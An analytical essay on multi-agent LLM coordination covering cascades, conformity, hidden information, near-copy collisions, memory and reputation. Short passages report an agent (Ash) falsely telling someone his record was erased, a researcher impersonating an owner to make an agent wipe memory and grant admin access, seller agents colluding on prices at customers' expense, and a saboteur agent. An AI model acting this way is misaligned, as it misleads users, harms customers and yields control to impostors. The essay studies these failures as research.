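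These experiments don't show that a model that free-rides in a game will also free-ride when it works with tools. In a public goods game, an agent chooses how many tokens to contribute and knows exactly what it will gain by keeping the rest. A coding agent usually gains nothing by writing fewer tests, unless it has its own budget to protect or its training rewarded short work. The self-organising teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues studied often had the opposite problem, with agents overwriting each other's files and redoing finished work. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the largest swarms opened hundreds of changes that they never merged.

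A direct test would give the same model the same coding task alone and in teams of different sizes, and penalize each agent for its own tool calls while the team shares the score. If agents did less work as their share of the score shrank, but did their part when they got full credit for it, that would be good evidence of free-riding.

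## Do agents follow one another into error?

An agent can save work by relying on its teammates' conclusions, and often it should. If two agents report that a fault is in the database, a third has good reason to start there. But if the second agent only copied the first, the third is relying on just one agent's opinion.

Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) showed how a whole line of sensible people can follow one another into error. So did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), which gave the phenomenon its usual name. In an information cascade, each person does best to follow the people ahead, whatever their own information suggests.

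### The first three decisions

Suppose the rowing club's site goes down, and the fault is equally likely to be in the database or the web server. Agents give their verdicts one after another. Each has a private clue that points to the right component 70% of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent picks a component at random.

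The first agent has only its own clue, so it follows that clue. Suppose it blames the database. If the second agent's clue also points to the database, the second agent agrees. If its clue points to the server, it has one clue for each and tosses a coin.

If the first two agents disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first. But suppose both blame the database and the third agent's clue points to the server. The first verdict reveals a database clue for certain. The second reveals less, because it may have come from a coin toss. The second agent would agree with the first 85% of the time if the database were at fault, and 65% of the time if it weren't. The odds that the database is at fault are therefore

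$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.85}{0.65} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 1.31,$$

or about 57%. The third agent should blame the database despite its own clue. So should the fourth and every later agent, since the third verdict would have been the same whatever the third clue was.

| First two verdicts | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% | Everyone else is right |
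| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% | Everyone else is wrong |
| One of each | 21% | The next two agents start again |

The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. A single agent is wrong 30% of the time, so a line of a thousand agents does only slightly better than one. If the agents instead voted using only their own clues, the majority would be wrong 8% of the time with 11 agents, 3% with 21, and less than 0.01% with 101.

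The 25% figure assumes that an agent facing a tie tosses a coin. In *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025), the agent follows its own clue instead. Under that rule, later agents can always infer the second clue from the second verdict, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to about 16%.

### What breaks a cascade

A long cascade looks like overwhelming agreement but contains very little evidence. As *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) explains, rational agents draw no conclusions from decisions made after the cascade began. In the example, the odds that the database is at fault stay at about 3 to 1 whether three agents or three thousand have blamed it.

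A cascade is therefore easy to break. An agent whose clue was right 80% of the time would have odds of 4 to 1 in favour of that clue, so it would follow the clue and ignore the other agents. An ordinary agent could also break the cascade by publishing its clue along with its verdict. One published clue pointing to the server would cut the odds to 1.31 to 1, and the next agent with a server clue would then follow its own clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why fashions and other mass behaviour can change suddenly.

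Agents can also agree on a wrong answer because they conform, which here means giving their peers' opinions more weight than the evidence warrants. They may also fail to share facts that only one of them has, which can lead the group to a wrong answer even if no agent copies another.

An experimenter can distinguish a rational cascade from conformity only by specifying how reliable the agent and its peers are. In one task in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), an agent has a 70% reliable clue about an investment and sees the decisions of one to three analysts, who are also right 70% of the time. A single analyst who disagrees only balances the agent's own clue, but if two or three disagree, the agent should follow them. Most experiments don't specify the peers' reliability, so they can measure how much agents follow each other but not whether they do so too much.

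### Popularity among agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested herding on a matter of taste. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people in separate online markets chose among the same unknown songs. Each agent saw 48 new song titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and others also saw the songs sorted by that number. For each of 13 models, they ran eight separate markets of 720 agents under each of these conditions, plus 1,440 agents that saw no numbers.

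Seeing the numbers changed what every model recommended. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than did its appeal to agents that had seen no numbers. In the human experiment, popularity moved closer to independent taste in 15 of 16 markets, and songs that people liked independently tended to recover, but such songs did not recover consistently among the agents.

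More capable models followed one another less. With a sorted list, GPT-5 strayed from its independent choices about as much as people did from theirs, while the small Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as much. The comparison with people is loose because the people listened to the songs and could sample as many as they liked.

The experiment shows that small early differences can grow when agents see a running total, which is a risk for any network that ranks plans, bug reports or job applicants by earlier agents' votes. It doesn't test for a rational cascade, because these agents had no private clues and no song was the right answer. It also isn't clear that they conformed too much. An agent that can read only four of 48 songs has some reason to start with the popular ones, and the effect shrank when agents could read 12.

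*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, claims that larger models are more prone to cascades. It reports that models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors, and concludes that the first agent's decision had determined the others'. High agreement isn't enough to show this, because copies of one model often agree without seeing each other's answers. Hashemi and colleagues' design is stronger because it compares each model with itself when it had nobody to follow.

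Researchers also use "cascade" for the spread of a post through a social network. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers can predict how far a post will spread by measuring when a single agent shares it. The measurement has to include both the number and the fraction of the agent's contacts who have shared the post. Before connecting thousands of agents, designers could perhaps use a similar test to find out how a rumour or a mistaken warning would spread.

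### When all the peers are wrong

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to make easy judgments after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. They gave the group's answer on about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), one of several recent studies that apply the method to language models.

The largest of these, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), tested 23 open-weight models on broad multiple-choice questions (MMLU), difficult science questions (GPQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). Each model first answered alone, then saw invented answers attributed to its peers and answered again. The table shows how often models switched from a right answer to the wrong one attributed to their peers.

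| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, sounding certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of these right answers were lucky guesses. Of the GPQA answers that models kept when one peer disagreed, they still gave up 34% when a group of four disagreed. Models conformed least on subjects where they performed well, and model size did not affect how much they conformed.

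The deference in these figures may have been sensible. On average, the models answered 37% of the GPQA questions correctly. Suppose four equally accurate peers worked independently and all chose the same option, which differed from the model's own. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, the odds favour the peers' answer over the model's by about 5 to 1. If the models made a mistake, it was to treat their peers as independent. In a real network, peers are often not independent, since agents may have read each other's answers or be copies of the same model.

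Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six invented peers. When three of the six peers were right, the models abandoned 15.6% of their own right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, but when all six were right, they corrected only 51.5% of their wrong ones.

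The comparison exaggerates this difference because it starts from a divided group that already favoured the right answer, so going to six wrong peers was a bigger change than going to six correct ones. The share of right answers that the small models gave up to a wrong group also ranged from 18% for Gemma-2-9B to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B. Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite in a larger sample. On MMLU, their models accepted a correct group's answer about 60% of the time but gave up only about 25% of their own right answers to a wrong group. Models are therefore not always easier to mislead than to correct.

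### Facts that only one agent has

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to study how groups fail to share facts. Every member has the facts that favour the wrong answer, while each fact that favours the right one is known to only one member. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups spend more of their discussion on the facts everyone has, and choose correctly less often than groups whose members each have all the facts.

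Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 of these tasks for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four agents must choose where to send people during a disaster. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two towns have shelter ready. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, so their facts together rule out the bridge. The other two agents have facts that together rule out the tunnel to the second town. North Hill, which can also be reached by a driveway, is the only safe choice.

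Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a fact once somebody mentioned it, but they seldom asked what the others knew and soon agreed on the answer that the shared facts suggested. Larger groups did worse. On three of the tasks, groups of people scored 38.5% and groups running on GPT-4.1 scored 23.3%. With all the facts, agents scored 73.3% and people 60.4%, so the agent groups fell further short of what they could have scored with full information.

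Anthropic ran a similar test on groups of four Claude agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job, with 400 episodes per model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

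These tasks are deliberately hard. Li and colleagues didn't tell the agents that they had different facts. They also had GPT-4.1 write most of the tasks, and kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually failed without the missing facts. In many real teams, agents at least know who has access to which logs. Anthropic's result suggests that better models can reduce the problem. But progress may be uneven, because Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups would do.

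### Averaging away the expert

A team can also give too little weight to what its best-informed member says. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent in each team had the reasoning behind the official ranking. Even when the others knew this agent was the expert, the team's ranking had about 82% more error than the expert's own.

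In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in heated suits. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. The gap between team and expert also widened as team size increased from two to eight.

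Simple averaging would produce this pattern. Suppose the expert correctly puts an item 13th and everyone else puts it fifth. The average is seventh in a team of four and sixth in a team of eight. Averaging also limits the damage from a saboteur. If three honest agents correctly put an item fifth and a fourth insists on 15th, the average is 7.5. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly got worse. They suggest that the agents' habit of compromise explains both findings. However, the teams with a saboteur had no expert, so nobody has measured the benefit and harm of compromise in the same team.

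The moon task used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are old and small. The study also tested stronger models on five sets of exam-style questions. Teams that didn't know who the expert was fell up to 41.1% short of an ideal team that always picks a member with the right answer if there is one. The study's summary wrongly attributes this figure to teams that did know. The ideal is also hard to match, because the best member changes from question to question. The uninformed teams were only slightly behind their best single model on four of the five sets. Teams that knew which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four. They still fell 4% to 24% short of the ideal, so they didn't defer as much as they should have, but the evidence against newer models is much weaker than the summary suggests.

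### Why a general dose of scepticism doesn't help

Agents that believe their peers too readily could be made more sceptical, and Anthropic's other test shows the appeal of doing so. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout was lying, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts said. Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time as the lying rate rose, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

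An agent catches the liar by noticing that one scout disagrees with the others. Always siding with the majority would therefore work with the scouts but fail in a hidden profile, where the agent that disagrees may be the only one with the decisive fact.

Suppose an agent receives 100 reports that only one colleague can vouch for, and 80 of them are true. If it believes 90% of them regardless of their content, it accepts 72 true reports and 18 false ones. If it believes only half, it accepts 40 true reports and ten false ones, so it avoids eight errors but misses 32 facts. To accept more true reports and fewer false ones, it has to tell them apart. If it could check the reports, and so accepted 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, it would accept 76 true reports and two false ones.

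Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off using five prompts intended to make models conform less. Every prompt that significantly helped models keep their right answers also made them less likely to accept correct answers from their peers. On MMLU, a prompt to reflect led models to keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers but accept 15.3 points fewer of their peers' correct answers.

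Asking models to reason through the question first improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects like mathematics and physics, where they could work out the answer themselves. It didn't help with factual recall, where they couldn't check an answer by reasoning. Mythos 5 likewise had the best results that Anthropic reports on both of its tests, and greater suspicion alone could not have produced both results.

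### What helps

If agents commit to an answer before they see anyone else's, no cascade can form, and the majority vote in the first example becomes possible. The harness has to count those first answers, because agents can still switch later, as Hussain and Nielbo's models did after answering alone. Discussion sometimes works better than voting, though. Pappu and colleagues' teams did better with discussion than with a simple vote on all five sets of questions, scoring 28% rather than 14% on the hardest. In a hidden profile, a vote before discussion would record the majority's mistake, since only 8% to 22% of Li and colleagues' agents were right at that stage.

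Agents should therefore pass on their evidence along with their verdicts, which solves the problem completely in the cascade model. With language models, it matters whether the recipient can check the evidence, because a one-line reason made wrong peers slightly more persuasive. The wording can also mislead. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports that when one agent described a figure as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later agents treated this as a warning, and rejections rose by 23% compared with a neutral description of the same data. In debates studied by Pitre and colleagues, letting agents look up documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required combining several facts, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

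A harness could also weight each agent's vote by its record. For independent agents that are right with known probability $p$, the best weight on a yes-or-no question is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. That is 2.20 for an agent that is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for one that is right 70% of the time, so one of the better agents should outvote two of the weaker ones but not three. The record has to come from the same kind of question, though, because in Pappu and colleagues' tests a weaker model sometimes had the right answer when a stronger one didn't.

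Protecting dissent is useful when the dissenter knows something. One correct dissenter lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA, but a devil's advocate that offered a second wrong answer made no reliable difference. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that Llama3-70B conformed much less when the majority against it shrank from six to three, while Qwen2-72B conformed more when one of six peers dissented. Appointing an agent to disagree is therefore a poor substitute for finding out what each agent knows. Li and colleagues report that a simple protocol for structuring agents' communication substantially improved their groups' choices. Before a team decides, its orchestrator could at least ask every member for relevant facts that nobody has mentioned.

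## Does it help that the agents are near-copies of one another?

Agents in a team often run on the same model, so they differ only in their instructions, memory and tools, and in the randomness in how the model picks words. Such near-copies should predict each other easily, and Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of firms without miscommunication relies partly on this. But they also tend to make the same choice when the task needs different ones, and a majority vote can't protect the team from a mistake that most of them make.

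### Two small games

Suppose two agents are building a rowing club's website and can't exchange messages. Each has to decide whether to store times in universal or local time, and either works as long as both choose the same one. Two copies that reason identically will always make the same choice.

Now suppose the database and the web page both need repairs, and each agent must pick one job. If both agents reason identically, they choose the same one every time. If each tosses a coin, they choose the same one half the time, and if somebody assigns them different jobs, this never happens.

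| How the agents choose | Same time format | Different jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical fixed choices | Always | Never |
| Independent coin tosses | Half the time | Half the time |
| Assignment in advance | Always | Always |

Real copies fall between the first two rows, because their choices vary somewhat at random. If each copy independently picks the first option with probability $p$, they choose alike with probability

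$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Suppose two near-copies choose independently between two options, and each picks the first with probability $p$. With $p = 0.9$, they agree on a time format 82% of the time but take different jobs only 18% of the time. Whatever the value of $p$, they take different jobs at most half the time. Larger teams are worse at dividing up jobs, and four agents choosing at random among four jobs cover all of them only 9% of the time.

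Copies can get past this limit by trying again. If two agents toss new coins after each collision, they have a 97% chance of making different choices within five rounds. They can also use any fact that distinguishes them. If the harness numbers the agents, agent 1 can take the first job on the list and agent 2 the second. Being copies may then help again, because both are likely to think of the same rule.

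### Agreeing without a leader

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether copies can settle on a shared name for something. They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same one and losing 50 otherwise. It could see its own last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

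The groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and within about 15 rounds with three of them. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups consistently settled on A, because the copies already overwhelmingly preferred it when they had no memory of any interaction.

With other letters, it is less clear that being copies helped. People also form conventions in experiments like this, and Ashery and colleagues didn't test groups that mixed models, so their results don't show whether copies agree faster.

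Similarity could even make coordination harder. With only two letters available, agents running on Llama 3.1 nearly always kept a letter that had worked and switched after a mismatch. If two agents that had just picked different letters met again, both would usually switch and so mismatch again. The reported probabilities imply that they would match only about 5% of the time on this second attempt and about 53% of the time on a third, when their choices would be less predictable. Changing partners helped the agents in the experiment avoid these repeated mismatches.

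Testing one copy alone may not reveal which convention a group will adopt. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory picked the letters Q and M about equally often, but groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M. Some conventions were also easy to overturn. Adding agents that always used the other letter could convert a group, and the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. One Llama 3.1 convention collapsed without any such agents.

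De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that copies can agree even without a reward. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone's current choice, and asked it to choose again. If $m$ is the first option's lead as a share of the group, the chance that an agent chose that option was approximately

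$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right],$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the majority attracts the agent.

Suppose 60% of the group favours the first option, so $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1$, the agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the split. With $\beta = 3.75$, the agent chooses it 82% of the time, so the majority grows. Complete agreement requires $\beta$ to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 3.5 for 1,000 agents. Larger groups therefore need a stronger pull towards the majority, but with most models the pull weakened as the group grew.

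This put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement at 1,000 came from a single run. De Marzo and colleagues found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026. That month, Öz (2026) noted in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no work to divide and no right answer to find. De Marzo told her the results don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

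### When everyone makes the same move

Agents on a software project often need to make different choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. Eighteen created a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and all eighteen named it "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, each agent in a swarm was free to build anything impressive. More than half chose either a compiler that could compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light. The agents could message each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

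Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The agents may not have done this mainly because they were copies. Any agent has an incentive to ask more often when its rivals do, so a mixture of models might have flooded the system too.

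Copies could in theory benefit from knowing that they will choose alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two players certain to make the same choice should therefore cooperate. Anthropic's agents played the game repeatedly and could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Their similarity did help in a pricing game, where sellers' agents matched each other's prices at customers' expense.

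Anthropic chose to report these examples, so they don't show how often copies collide. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measured how often they do, with a puzzle that computer scientists have used since the 1960s. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five grab the left fork at once, each waits for a fork that its neighbour is holding, and nobody can eat. Programmers call this a deadlock, and it can also happen when programs lock files or databases that other programs need.

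When the agents acted simultaneously and couldn't communicate, GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 agents in 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents in 90%. Players that chose their actions at random deadlocked in only 13%. Each model was tested in 20 to 30 episodes, so the difference between GPT-5.2 and random play could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude ate more meals per turn than the random players, so the deadlock rates alone understate how well they did.

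Having agents act one at a time prevented deadlocks with GPT-5.2 and Gemini, but Claude still failed in 60% of episodes, largely because its agents kept choosing to wait. The researchers then tried several ways to reduce deadlocks when Gemini agents acted simultaneously.

| Change | Episodes with deadlock | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last five turns | 90% | 0.27 |
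| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even-numbered seats take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0% | 0.73 |

The last two rows, random waiting and the seating rule, correspond to coin tosses and assignment in the game with two jobs. Both prevented deadlocks, but random waiting wasted turns, and the seating rule produced more than twice as many meals. The seating rule also needed no messages, only a number for each agent.

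Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock, but their results don't rule out capability. Deadlock rates varied widely among models under the same protocol, and they tested the successful remedies in the table only on the model that deadlocked most. The deadlock rate fell to 10% when they seated ten Gemini agents instead of five, so adding copies doesn't always cause more collisions, at least when the number of forks grows with the number of agents.

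### How many opinions is a team worth?

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes when they judge the same question. Suppose $n$ agents each estimate a number, their errors are typically the same size, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is $r$. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the agents' average is $1+(n-1)r$ times what it would be if they were independent, so the team is worth

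$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent opinions. Ten agents with $r = 0.5$ count as $10/5.5$, or about 1.8. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of agents can count as more than two. The formula is exact for averages of this kind, but only a rough guide to majority votes.

Even different models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. More accurate models were more likely to share errors, even when they came from different companies.

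The 60% is not a value of $r$. Picking at random is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Flawed questions can also make models look alike. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors in a sample of 46 questions, and lists mistakes in the questions as a possible cause.

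Kim, Garg and colleagues measured the correlation between models' errors in another test, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. They treated the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, ten models count as about 1.5 independent opinions. The measured correlation probably overstates the overlap, since an unusual human rating makes all the models appear to err in the same direction.

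Shared errors also make models worse at checking each other. When the researchers used one model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

### Mixing models

Using different models can help if their errors are less correlated. Suppose a team of ten has five agents on each of two models, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 between agents on the same model and 0.2 between agents on different ones. The team then counts as 2.5 independent opinions, compared with 1.8 if all ten agents used the same model. But if the second model is much less accurate, its errors could outweigh this benefit.

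Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an NTT Research experiment in which each agent saw a different part of a hidden flag and the group had to name the country. Among teams of eight, those that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did best. According to Shaw, GPT-4o relied more on what it had seen, while GPT-5.4 considered more alternatives. The best team had a GPT-5.4 manager that read reports from GPT-4o observers. The same arrangement with a GPT-4o manager did much worse.

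The account gives no scores for these teams, and the underlying paper is still under review. The gap between the two managers suggests it mattered which model did which job, so mixing models at random might not have helped. Cohere's mixed team of Sol and Luna agents cost less but scored lower than its all-Sol team.

### Do different memories and roles make copies differ enough?

Persistent agents that start as copies will build up different memories. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude. In the naming game, the same Llama 3.1 model picked M anywhere from almost never to almost always after two rounds, depending on its memory. But memory made no detectable difference to Gemini's deadlocks. Remembering past turns may not help if everyone remembers much the same thing. Differences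 in memory can also disappear. Once a naming group had agreed, each agent's recent memory contained only the shared letter.

Assigning roles addresses duplicated work more directly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that developers often coordinate agents by hard-coding their roles. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a project in which one agent is responsible for the data analysis, another enforces the design standard, and a third combines the research. Agents can then pass each task to the agent with the memory and access it needs.

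A role has to be specific enough to determine who does what. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* summarises Anthropic's advice on its research system, including the warning that agents without detailed task descriptions can "duplicate work, leave gaps, or fail to find necessary information". In the game-building experiment, telling agents which types of team to form made little difference, perhaps because many agents could still choose the same piece of work.

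A role may change what a copy works on without changing the mistakes it makes. If a coding agent overlooks a fault, a tester running on the same model may overlook it too when reading the same code. The tester is more likely to find the fault if it can run the program or read a log that the coding agent never saw. None of these studies measured how much different memories or roles reduce the correlation between copies' errors. Researchers could measure this by giving the same questions to copies with identical memories, copies with different memories, and different models.

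## What does lasting memory change?

A language model starts every session with no record of the last one. A persistent agent appears to remember because its harness saves text during one session and puts some of it into the prompt of a later one.

### How deployed agents remember

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, describes how memory works in OpenClaw, the open-source harness that ran its agents. Each agent has a file of long-term memories, a daily log, and a tool that searches these files by meaning. Other files hold its instructions, its persona and facts about its user, and the harness puts these into the prompt on every turn. Before the harness compresses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important. The agent can edit all of these files, including its instructions. If several agents share a file, a note by one can end up in another's prompt.

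In one long conversation, the model has the whole exchange in order and can tell who said what. A memory file contains only what the agent chose to save, often without the source or the reason. The file can also conflict with the conversation. An agent called Ash had named six researchers in a public post, and one of them demanded that it forget him. Ash removed the names from its files and told him the record was gone. But the conversation was still in its prompt, and Ash later admitted to another researcher that it knew him.

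Ding and colleagues point out that memory lets an agent avoid repeating work and adapt to a particular user or codebase without retraining. One agent's experience can also help another. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Doug had learned to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach another agent, Mira. Doug's first method failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. Doug then suggested workarounds, and one of them worked.

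### Why an agent might cooperate with a partner it will meet again

Memory can also give agents a reason to treat each other well. Suppose the agents of two rowing clubs regularly check each other's race entries. If both check carefully, each club gains 3, and if both are careless, each gains 1. If only one is careful, the careless agent's club gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If the agents meet only once, each agent's club gains more when that agent is careless, whatever the other does, just as a player in a one-shot contribution game gains more by not contributing.

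Now suppose that after each meeting there is a probability $d$ of another, and that each agent is careful until the other is careless, then careless for ever after. Call the gain from exploiting a careful partner $T$, the gain from mutual care $R$, and the gain from mutual carelessness $P$. An agent that stays careful expects $R + dR + d^2R + \dots$, which adds up to $R/(1-d)$. An agent that exploits its partner gets $T$ once and $P$ from then on. Staying careful is at least as good if

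$$\frac{R}{1-d} \ge T + \frac{dP}{1-d}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad d \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With gains of 5, 3 and 1, $d$ must be at least $(5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$. If $d$ is 0.8, staying careful is worth 15 on average and exploiting the partner is worth 9. If $d$ is 0.3, staying careful is worth 4.3 and exploiting the partner is worth 5.4.

For AI agents, $d$ should be the chance that the two meet again with their memory of each other intact. If a reset erases that memory, an agent that cheated does as well from then on as one that didn't. Suppose the clubs' agents have an 80% chance of meeting again, but their notes survive only 60% of the time. Then $d$ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just too low for cooperation to last. If the notes survived 70% of the time, $d$ would be 0.56, and cooperation could last.

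The condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each agent expects the other to be careless, each still does best by being careless too. Cooperation also breaks down if both know which meeting will be the last. Neither has any future cooperation to lose by cheating in that meeting, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. The calculation also assumes that the agents care about later gains, which for a language model depends on its training and instructions.

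### Wiped records and new names

When agents rarely meet the same partner twice, they need to know how a new partner treated others, which requires names that last. An agent that can discard its name could cheat every partner and earn 5 each time, while honest agents earn 3.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem for anonymous internet users in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They showed that cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a record, and that no other arrangement can do significantly better in their model. In the rowing example, suppose established agents are careless with any newcomer, which must be careful anyway and so earns nothing in its first meeting. An established agent that cheats and comes back under a new name gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next meeting. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if $3d \ge 2$, so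 $d$ has to be at least 0.67 instead of 0.5. Honest newcomers also lose 3 each in their first meeting.

Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, which shut out people who can't afford them, and free names that nobody can replace. For AI agents, the equivalent of such a name might be a record attached to the owner. Otherwise, an owner could run ten copies under different names, let one cheat, and replace it when its reputation was ruined.

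An agent can change even if its name is permanent, because its owner can change its model and an attacker can change its files. A researcher impersonating the owner of the agent Ash got Ash to wipe its memory files and hand over administrative access. Anyone relying on Ash's past conduct would then have been dealing with an agent under somebody else's control.

### Giving agents a reputation

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, and two other games. After each meeting, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner, including a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay in contact. Agents could also gossip about each other. The table shows how often they cooperated at the end of the games.

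| What the agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving scheme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The agents in the last row still had an ordinary memory of what they had seen, so memory alone didn't keep them cooperating. They needed to use it to judge their partners and act on those judgements. Gossip added little, perhaps because agents could already judge the partners they had met. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was praise, so it contained few warnings.

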